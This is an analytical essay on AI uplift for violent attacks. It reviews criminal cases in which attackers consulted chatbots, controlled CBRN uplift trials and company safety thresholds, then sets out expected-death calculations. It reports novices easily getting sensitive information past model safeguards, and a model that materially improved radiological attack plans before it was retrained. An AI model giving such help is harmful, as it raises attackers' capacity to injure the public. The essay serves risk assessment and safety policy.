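In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner. Chat logs from the case show that Ikner had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when its student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has alleged that ChatGPT also advised him on guns and ammunition. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage violence.

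The logs are good evidence that the suspect used ChatGPT while preparing, but not that he needed it. The handgun had belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, and a student could learn when a campus building is busy by walking through it. ChatGPT's answers about guns might have mattered more if he had little experience with them. As at Tumbler Ridge, the argument that ChatGPT had a large effect depends on whether the conversations made an attack more likely in the first place.

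Long preparation with a chatbot does not always lead to a deadly attack. Court records show that a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. He injured three classmates in May 2025, and all of them survived.

### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs explosions

On January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns, and the local sheriff called it the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. But Livelsberger was a serving Army Special Forces soldier, so he knew far more about weapons than most people. OpenAI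 said ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and warned against illegal activity.

That May, Guy Edward Bartkus died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast injured four other people and badly damaged the building. According to a federal criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors alleged that Park had supplied about 270 pounds of a chemical used in bombs and had run experiments with Bartkus in a garage. Park died in custody the next month, so the case never went to trial.

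If the complaint is accurate, Bartkus got his materials and some of his practical help from Park, which makes the AI's contribution hard to separate from Park's. The case is nonetheless more worrying than Las Vegas because Bartkus, who had no military training, built a large bomb that worked. Neither explosion killed anyone but the attacker, though the clinic bombing could have if a few more people had been near the entrance. Two cases are too few to infer much about how deadly AI-assisted bombs will be.

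### Why cases cannot measure uplift

Uplift is the difference between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it, and a case shows only the first. Investigators can read the questions Livelsberger asked the chatbot, but they cannot observe what he would have done without it. He might have found the answers through a search engine, built a worse device or given up.

An attacker's use of a chatbot is also limited evidence that it helped. More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers would use it even if it gave them no advantage, just as many attackers own smartphones. To learn whether chatbots make people more dangerous, researchers would need data that the known cases don't provide: how users compare with similar people who don't use chatbots, and how many people ask about violence but never act.

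Cases can also understate AI's effects. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves no record with an AI company, and police may miss AI use if they recover no devices. Journalists mostly cover attacks that happen, so they rarely report plots that a chatbot's refusal discouraged or a company's report helped stop. These gaps hide both harms and benefits, and it isn't clear which they hide more of.

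National statistics are too noisy to show how much AI adds to conventional attacks. In a country that averages ten bombings a year, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about three. If AI increased bombings by 10 percent, it would add one a year, and distinguishing that increase from chance would take decades of data. The low global toll of terrorism in 2025, when chatbots were already common, is evidence against a sudden, very large effect. It is compatible with a moderate one, especially since wars in the Sahel affect the total far more than AI does.

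A controlled study would be much more informative, but none appears to have been published on conventional attacks. Researchers would randomly give some participants a chatbot and a search engine and others only the search engine, then have experts score the results without knowing which group produced them. Biologists have already run trials of this kind with harmless substitutes for dangerous laboratory work. A study of bombings could compare written plans or use safe engineering tasks that require the same skills. Such a study would provide some evidence about success rates and perhaps about deaths per attack, but not about whether chatbots cause more people to attempt attacks, because the researchers would choose the participants.

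Weapons software would be easier to study than explosives. Anthropic already has a drone simulator and a way to score results, but it has tested only models working alone. It could ask programmers to write the same guidance software with and without Claude, then test it in the simulator instead of on real drones.

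## What AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

Researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps people with CBRN weapons, but nobody appears to have done the same for bombs and guns. In the trials, AI models helped novices a great deal with biology questions on a computer but much less with laboratory work. How much they helped with attack plans depended on the weapon.

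An uplift trial compares novices who can use an AI model with a control group that has only a search engine. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the model. The experts who grade the results don't know which group produced them, so one who worries about AI can't favor the model's users.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio. If 10 percent of the control group complete a task and 15 percent of the group using the model do, the ratio is 1.5. The meaning of the ratio depends on the task, since doubling someone's score on a virology test does not double their chance of making a virus.

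The ratio also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the trial measured only how much Beam's release would add to the help already available, which could be zero even if both models helped a great deal.

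### Amazon's trial of attack plans

In July 2026, Amazon published one of the largest uplift trials so far in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026). The trial tested a model the company had not yet released. Its 527 participants wrote attack plans for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Most knew a little of the relevant science. Those who planned a chemical attack, for example, had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a chemistry degree.

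Each participant received an assigned weapon, target and budget, along with a one-page profile of an imagined attacker. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a large public event. Casualties included serious infections and exposure to dangerous radiation, so a plan could meet this goal without killing anyone. In the nuclear scenario, the attacker had $75,000 to obtain material for one weapon and smuggle it across a border.

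The floor of 100 is far below the thousands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the biological scenario used the bacterium that causes tularemia, which does not spread from person to person. The study therefore covers the "lesser" threats that Hersman and Nelson want companies to test but provides little evidence about pandemic viruses.

Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups, each with 35 to 49 people per weapon. A control group planned for six hours without the model, and a treatment group for six hours with it. A crossover group planned without the model on one day, then spent four hours on another day improving the same plans with it.

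This design separates two kinds of help. "Generative" uplift is help with writing a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. "Revisionist" uplift is help with improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after using the model. Because no group revised its plans without the model, some of the improvement could have come from the four extra hours.

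Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. Scientists judged whether the technical steps were accurate and complete, and specialists in terrorism or organized crime judged whether the attacker could carry out the plan without being caught. Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the same measure improved significantly in both comparisons, and by at least 10 percent of its range, which is one point on the 11-point accuracy scale or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success.

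Only the radiological plans met this standard, meaning the model improved at least one measure by that much both for people starting from scratch and for people revising.

| Weapon | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instructions | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of reaching 100 casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
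| Biological | 19% | 7% | 3% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (obtaining and smuggling material) | Not assessed | No |

The chances in the table are for plans written or revised with the model, and each is the lower of the two expert panels' averages. They don't measure uplift on their own, because they don't include the control group's results.

Expert-level instructions evidently do not guarantee uplift. Chemical plans were rated expert-level as often as radiological ones, yet the model did not materially improve them. One likely explanation is that people with a search engine could find instructions nearly as good. The model's help with the practical side of existing chemical plans came close to the standard for uplift, but Gupta and colleagues found no improvement in the science.

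The effect also depended on when participants began using the model. Scientists gave radiological plans a 28 percent chance of delivering the weapon if participants had used the model from the start, but only 17 percent if they had first planned alone and then revised their plans with it. Operations specialists rated the revised plans higher, at 28 percent compared with 21 percent. Perhaps people who had already chosen a poor technical approach were reluctant to drop it, while the extra hours helped them with logistics.

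The negative results for the other weapons do not rule out moderate uplift, because the groups were fairly small and Gupta and colleagues used a strict statistical correction to account for testing many measures at once. Amazon then retrained the model to resist the radiological requests and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The weapons for which Amazon confirmed uplift are radiological, and neither Anthropic's main policy nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold for them. The twelve radiological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database killed nobody. Measured uplift is therefore a poor guide both to which weapons the companies list and to how many people a weapon is likely to kill.

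### From RAND's trial to the laboratory

Earlier trials focused on biology. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 64 percent of the time. But with 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

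Models have improved greatly since. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Novices can now use some of that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the true ratio probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9.

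The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that the novices used them poorly and that uplift could grow as people learn to use them better. Nearly 90 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

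*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, a laboratory trial whose results surprised the forecasters. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

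Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing human cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

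So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and attributes many of the failures to wrong materials or methods. Many people had taken the result as proof that novices fail for lack of hands-on skill. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who had a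 workable approach, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

If everyone who ordered materials had started with a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people careful enough to choose the right DNA were probably also more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, and the 2025 results offer little reassurance about today's models.

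### From a good plan to a working weapon

Someone with a plan still has to get materials, make the agent, prepare it for release and release it before the police intervene. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with a 50 percent chance at each of these four steps has about a 6 percent chance overall. If a model increases the chance at one step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about 11 percent. If it instead increases the chance at all four steps to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to about 13 percent. A model that helps a lot with one step may therefore add less danger than one that helps a little with every step.

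Many past plots failed, and few caused mass casualties. Gupta and colleagues counted 387 chemical plots in START's data in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. Plotters used a chemical in 214 of them, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Plotters used an agent in 23 of 89 biological plots and three of 42 radiological ones, and none of these reached 100 casualties. Amazon's experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 23 percent chance of delivering the weapon, about three times the historical rate of 7 percent. Either the plans were much better than those of past plotters or the experts overestimated their chances, and it would be unethical to carry out a plan to find out.

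Specialists disagree most about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. People can learn precise liquid handling within weeks, even without a teacher, but they need years of experience to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. The researchers think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, so society should not rely on novices' inexperience for protection.

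The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, about 94 percent of all participants had not completed the core tasks. Participants also did not have to do some of a real attacker's hardest work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory in secret. However, a determined attacker could practice for longer than eight weeks.

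Automation may make hands-on skill a weaker obstacle than it was for the people in Active Site's trial. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The laboratory has not shown that a novice could do dangerous work, because people still built it, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

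Even a large gain in the laboratory would not increase attacks in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants associated a fivefold uplift with only about twice the chance of an outbreak.

### What Anthropic's system cards conclude

Companies have to decide about new models before such questions are settled, and they publish their conclusions in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has two weapons thresholds in its system cards, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

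All the Claude models in the table below reached CB-1, in Anthropic's judgment, and none reached CB-2.

| Model | Date of assessment | Anthropic's view of CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Not reached, because of weaknesses it shares with Mythos 5.1 |

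In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic was still somewhat uncertain about its judgment on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to stand in for scarce experts. These judgments may not all use the same standard, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes.

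Trials with novices don't measure how much AI helps attackers who already have skills and resources. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and are better able to judge the answers. Amazon's trial included students partway through a biology degree but left out people with more training, on the grounds that they could already plan or carry out an attack without a model. But AI would still make such a person more dangerous if it raised their chance of success from one in ten to three in ten, and a trial of novices would miss that change. The Yemeni missile developers are a similar case with conventional weapons, because they already had the hardware and the expertise to use Claude's code.

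Anthropic limits who can use its models without full safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

### Acting before the evidence was in

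Anthropic first adopted stronger protections of this kind, which it calls "ASL-3", when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not confirmed that the model gave enough uplift to require them, but Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that it could not rule this out.

The evidence was suggestive but limited. In Anthropic's own trial, novices who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues write that the company's trials contributed to the decision.

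The case for acting anyway depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Unnecessary safeguards would block some harmless questions from biologists, but Anthropic could loosen them later. Without safeguards that turned out to be necessary, the model might contribute to an attack that nobody could undo. Waiting for firm evidence would also have taken too long. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because the filters take months to build.

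Participants in the Active Site trial could use Opus 4, but AI helped them little in the laboratory. The protections for that model may therefore have been premature, although the trial was too small to establish this.

Requiring a company to rule out a danger is much more demanding than requiring it to confirm one. Anthropic applies the stricter requirement only to dangers that have a threshold, so its policy does not require it to rule out that a model significantly helps a novice build a truck bomb.

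### How the available evidence steers priorities

Researchers have tested AI assistance with CBRN weapons in controlled trials, but there are almost no real cases of AI-assisted CBRN attacks. For conventional violence, there are real cases but no published controlled trial. The closest CBRN cases are the five that Gounder (2026) describes in *Anthropic report*, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. That research could have been misused, whereas the bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs set off their devices. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because trials cannot show whether AI leads more people to attack, and real cases cannot show what an attacker would have done without AI.

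This difference can influence priorities without anyone intending it. Companies test for the dangers on their lists, and the results give them reasons to keep those dangers there. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is measurable, which favors dangers that can already be measured. Companies learn of shootings and bombings mainly through police inquiries, lawsuits and news reports, which are more likely to prompt new usage rules than a new capability threshold.

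Research can also make a danger look smaller. Most of the CBRN trials found less uplift than people had feared, and the laboratory trial led more forecasters to lower their estimates of outbreak risk than to raise them. Nobody has had the same chance to correct their beliefs about explosives, because there have been no similar trials. Comparing the fourfold improvement measured on biology questions with the absence of a figure for bombs therefore shows only that researchers have studied one more than the other.

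Researchers had a good reason to look at biology first. Society can learn from a failed car bomb, but the first successful attack with a pandemic virus might kill millions, so researchers cannot wait for attacks to study. This does not explain why Amazon's study, which was limited to attacks with at least 100 casualties, should include radiological weapons and leave out explosives. Amazon already had 32 experts on terrorism and organized crime among its graders. If it had added a truck bomb as a fifth scenario and recruited a few explosives engineers, it could have measured uplift for conventional and CBRN attacks on the same scale.

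## Comparing the expected harm

Nobody has measured on one scale how much AI helps bombers and how much it helps people who want to start an epidemic, but a calculation can show which assumptions favor each side. The expected harm from any kind of attack is the number of attempts a year (N), times the share that succeed (P), times the average harm of a success (h). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this formula to each route to harm and counts AI's effect as the change in the product:

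added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides AI's help to hackers in much the same way. "Volume uplift" means more attacks, "efficacy uplift" means a higher chance of success, and "target uplift" means the ability to hit larger or better-defended victims, which increases the harm from each successful attack.

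Because the three effects compound, a 5 percent rise in each increases deaths by about 16 percent (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.158). A single number, the proportional rise in deaths, can therefore stand for all three effects:

extra conventional deaths a year = baseline deaths × share of attacks AI assists × proportional rise in deaths in those attacks

The share matters because AI can't help an attacker who doesn't use it. The formula also assumes that assisted attacks are about as deadly as other attacks, which may be wrong. More than half of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred in the Sahel, so if chatbots mostly assist lone attackers in rich countries, assisted attacks account for a smaller share of deaths than of attacks.

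For a rare catastrophe the calculation is shorter:

extra catastrophic deaths a year = added yearly probability × deaths per event

### A worked example

The Global Terrorism Database gives a baseline of about 6,800 deaths a year. If AI assisted 20 percent of attacks and made those attacks 10 percent deadlier overall, counting any additional attacks it caused, it would add 136 deaths a year (6,800 × 0.20 × 0.10), a 2 percent increase. The 20 and 10 percent figures are assumptions, because no study has measured them.

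The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on a test. Multiplying the difference of 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Even this minimum is almost nine times the figure for conventional terrorism.

Much of that gap comes from the example's assumption that AI multiplies the risk of an epidemic by five but raises deaths from terrorism by only 2 percent. If AI multiplied terrorism deaths by five as well, it would add 27,200 deaths a year.

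There is good reason to expect AI to have a larger proportional effect on epidemics than on conventional attacks. Very few people can make a dangerous virus, so a model that taught the skill could multiply the number of capable attackers, whereas millions of people can already fire a gun or drive a truck into a crowd. But this doesn't support the particular figures of fivefold and 2 percent. For AI-assisted terrorism to add 1,200 deaths a year, the fifth of attacks that AI assisted would have to become 88 percent deadlier. If AI assisted every attack, an 18 percent rise would be enough.

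The figure for epidemics may also be too high. In the institute's later survey, the median forecast was still 0.3 percent after a model had matched the virologists. If AI adds only 0.1 percentage points, the minimum falls to 100 deaths a year, below the 136 from terrorism. The ranking then depends on how many people an epidemic would kill.

### The break-even point

The two sides are equal when the added probability of a catastrophe, times its death toll, equals the extra deaths from conventional attacks:

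break-even probability = extra conventional deaths a year ÷ deaths per event

If the epidemic would kill one million people, AI would only have to raise its yearly risk by 136 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0136 percentage points, for the expected deaths to match the conventional deaths. That would take the risk from 0.3 percent to 0.3136 percent. The survey can't measure such a small change, because its median answers moved in steps of a tenth of a percentage point or more.

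People who disagree about the existing risk will therefore reach different conclusions even if they agree about how much AI multiplies it. In the later survey, a quarter of the participants put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or less. If they are right, AI could triple the risk and still add no more than 0.01 percentage points, or 100 expected deaths a year if each event kills a million people. Another quarter put the risk at 1 percent or more, and at that level a relative increase of 1.4 percent would be enough to reach the break-even point.

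The comparison depends just as much on the assumed death toll. Righetti compared several estimates of the average toll of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and most fell between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The break-even probability is 0.003 percent for a toll of 4.5 million and 0.034 percent for 400,000. The choice of historical data and the treatment of a few extreme events can therefore change the break-even probability more than tenfold.

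### Homicide as the baseline

The case for giving conventional violence more weight is much stronger if the baseline includes ordinary murder. UNODC reports that there are usually between 400,000 and 450,000 homicides a year worldwide. Suppose there are 450,000, AI assists 5 percent of them, and deaths in those cases rise by 5 percent. AI would then cause 1,125 extra deaths a year, nearly as many as the 1,200 from epidemics. With the more recent figure of about 415,000 homicides, the result is about 1,040.

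Both percentages are smaller than in the terrorism example, but they still imply that AI assists more than 20,000 killings a year. That estimate may be far too high, because many homicides follow sudden quarrels. If AI assisted 1 percent of homicides and raised deaths in those cases by 1 percent, it would add only 45 deaths a year.

The UN's figures for intentional homicide include terrorist killings, according to Our World in Data's *Homicides*, so adding the results for terrorism and homicide would count those killings twice.

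| Case | Assumptions | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, worked example | 6,800 baseline deaths; AI assists 20%; 10% rise | 136 |
| Terrorism, larger effect | 6,800 baseline deaths; AI assists 50%; 30% rise | 1,020 |
| Homicide, worked example | 450,000 baseline deaths; AI assists 5%; 5% rise | 1,125 |
| Homicide, smaller effect | 450,000 baseline deaths; AI assists 1%; 1% rise | 45 |
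| Epidemic, worked example | 1.2 points of added risk; 100,000 deaths | 1,200 |
| Epidemic, smaller added risk | 0.1 points of added risk; 100,000 deaths | 100 |
| Epidemic, smaller added risk but higher toll | 0.1 points of added risk; 1 million deaths | 1,000 |
| Epidemic, higher toll | 1.2 points of added risk; 2.5 million deaths | 30,000 |

The ranking depends on which two rows are compared, but the epidemic figures can go much higher without extreme assumptions. The last row combines the experts' added risk with Righetti's average toll. To match that figure, AI would have to increase the world's homicides by nearly 7 percent or multiply terrorism deaths by more than five.

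### Separating the parts of CBRN

So far the comparison has been with a contagious virus, but CBRN covers other dangers too. If AI adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a chemical attack that kills 100 people, it adds one expected death a year. The same increase in the risk of an equally deadly truck bombing also adds one expected death a year.

The death tolls in the table below are illustrative. The last column shows how much AI would have to add to match the 136 deaths from conventional terrorism.

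| Attack | Deaths per attack | Deaths a year for each added percentage point | Increase that matches 136 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | 100 | 1 | 1.4 more attacks a year |
| Chemical attack | 100 | 1 | 1.4 more attacks a year |
| Dirty bomb | 10 | 0.1 | 14 more attacks a year |
| Nuclear explosion in a city | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.136 percentage points |
| Anthrax sprayed over a city | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.0136 percentage points |
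| Contagious virus | 2.5 million | 25,000 | 0.0054 percentage points |

Large chemical attacks have been much rarer than the table would require. Gupta and colleagues count 11 chemical plots with 100 or more casualties, including injuries, over roughly three decades, or about one every three years. Even if AI doubled that rate and every additional attack killed 100 people, it would add only about 35 deaths a year. Each percentage point that AI added to the annual probability of an attack on the scale of Halabja, which killed 5,000 people, would add 50 expected deaths a year, but that attack required an air force.

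Among CBRN weapons, radiological weapons have the weakest case for priority based on deaths, although they are the only ones for which Amazon's trial found material uplift. The worst radiological plot that Gupta and colleagues counted caused 50 casualties. Death counts leave out the great economic damage a dirty bomb could do by making part of a city unusable.

A nuclear explosion would cause severe harm, but a chatbot can do little about the shortage of nuclear material. Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, and authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. That suggests thieves kept it about 17 percent of the time, though undiscovered thefts would raise the figure. AI might help a smuggler plan a route, but someone would still have to find the material and build a working bomb.

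Biological weapons that don't spread from person to person fall in between. Only four of the 89 biological plots that Gupta and colleagues counted caused ten or more casualties. An anthrax attack could kill as many people as some epidemics, but only if the attacker produced a large amount of anthrax and sprayed it effectively.

The argument for putting CBRN ahead of conventional weapons therefore depends mostly on contagious agents. It gives little support to a framework that covers small chemical attacks but not bombs that would kill as many people. A company could still defend that choice by showing that its model helps much more with chemical weapons than with bombs, but Amazon's trial found no material uplift for chemical plans.

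### What published risk models add

The most detailed published model of the biological risk supports a large gap between its expected harm and that of conventional violence. In Righetti's scenario of more capable AI, expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. The 11 reviewers' median estimate rises from 2,000 to 8,000. The six subject-matter experts among them expected AI to add less, with their median rising from 5,000 to 7,000. Even that increase of 2,000 is well above the 136 for terrorism and somewhat above the 1,125 for homicide.

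These figures are for a future scenario without new safeguards, while the conventional examples could involve chatbots already on sale. A fairer comparison would include the help that the same future AI could give a bomber or an assassin. If it could plan a biological attack while avoiding detection, it could presumably help with conventional attacks too.

The factors in Righetti's model also interact strongly. If about 10 percent of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, but no more of them had the skill, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. The interaction matters because people who learn that a chatbot makes an attack easier may become more willing to try it. The same could happen with bombs, so an estimate based only on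 how much AI improves existing plots may be too low.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite tools. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage roughly tripled, and expected damages rose two- to fivefold. The paper's model, like the modelling of biological viruses, assumes that a lack of skill holds attackers back, so a large gain in skill has a large effect.

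Small attacks can account for most of the expected harm in a calculation that includes them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models AI as adding about $68 billion a year to a baseline of about $500 billion in cybercrime damage. About 73 percent of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, not from the elite attacks that usually worry people. The argument for counting shootings and bombings is similar. However, the researchers chose most of the model's inputs themselves, so the breakdown is an illustration rather than a measurement. The same proportional rise in terrorism deaths would add about 920 a year, but the true figure is probably lower because software spreads much more easily than bombs.

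The same paper gives no number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. It also notes that estimates made by multiplying the chances of success at each step often mistakenly leave out alternative routes. An attacker who can't synthesize a pathogen might steal a sample or collect one from nature. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. A model that includes only one of them would make the attack look much harder than it is.

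Researchers could build a similar model for bombs with existing methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating a baseline risk without AI, choosing a measure of AI's ability, such as a test score, and asking experts how that ability would change each factor in the risk. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of plausible values to produce a range of risk estimates. The baseline for bombs is already fairly well known, but researchers lack the test scores and expert estimates. For pandemics, they have test scores and forecasts but no past attacks from which to calculate a baseline.

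### The Delphi survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the risks they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

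One of the 24 risks was "weapons & cyberattacks". On average, the experts gave it a 21 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5 percent) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The estimate fell to 12 percent if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8 percent included this one, more than named any other risk.

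The survey can't show whether CBRN deserves priority over conventional weapons, because it groups CBRN weapons, high-yield explosives, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks in one category. One expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a swarm of armed drones. Unlike most company frameworks, the survey does at least group high-yield explosives with CBRN weapons.

It is also impossible to convert the 21 percent into expected deaths, because some of the catastrophes it covers could be purely financial, or consist of severe damage to democracy or privacy. If each catastrophe killed a million people, 21 percent spread evenly over five years, or about 4.6 percent a year, would mean 46,000 expected deaths a year. The next level down, "severe", reaches up to a million deaths, so it could include both a bombing that killed 150 people and an epidemic that killed 900,000.

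The panel may also have been unusually worried. The researchers note that its members were AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues. A new survey could help settle the dispute if it had separate questions for each type of weapon and counted only deaths.

### What the sum leaves out

Counting injuries as well as deaths would change the comparison less than one might expect, because chemical attacks injure more people per death than conventional attacks do. *Terrorist Attacks against Concerts and Festivals* counts 802 deaths and 3,439 injuries in 146 attacks, and a quarter of the injuries came from the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas festival. The Tokyo sarin attack alone accounts for about 60 percent of the people wounded in the attacks covered by *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East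 Asia from 1970 through 2020*.

If each injury counted as a tenth of a death, the recorded harm from CBRN attacks would rise by about 150 percent, compared with about 15 percent for terrorism as a whole. CBRN would still account for less than 1 percent of the total. An epidemic would make many more people ill than it killed, so including nonfatal harm would not strengthen the case for giving conventional violence more weight relative to pandemics.

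The harm from fear and political reaction is harder to count. The anthrax letters changed national policy, but conventional attacks have started wars. In 1914, a gunman in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, setting off a crisis that led to a war in which millions died. The September 11 attacks led to wars that killed far more people than the attacks themselves. Conventional violence can therefore cause catastrophes indirectly, and the table does not include this harm.

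Conventional wars may also make CBRN attacks more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. If AI helps armed groups fight such wars, part of the CBRN risk comes from its help with conventional weapons, and a calculation that treats conventional and CBRN harm as separate would miss that part.

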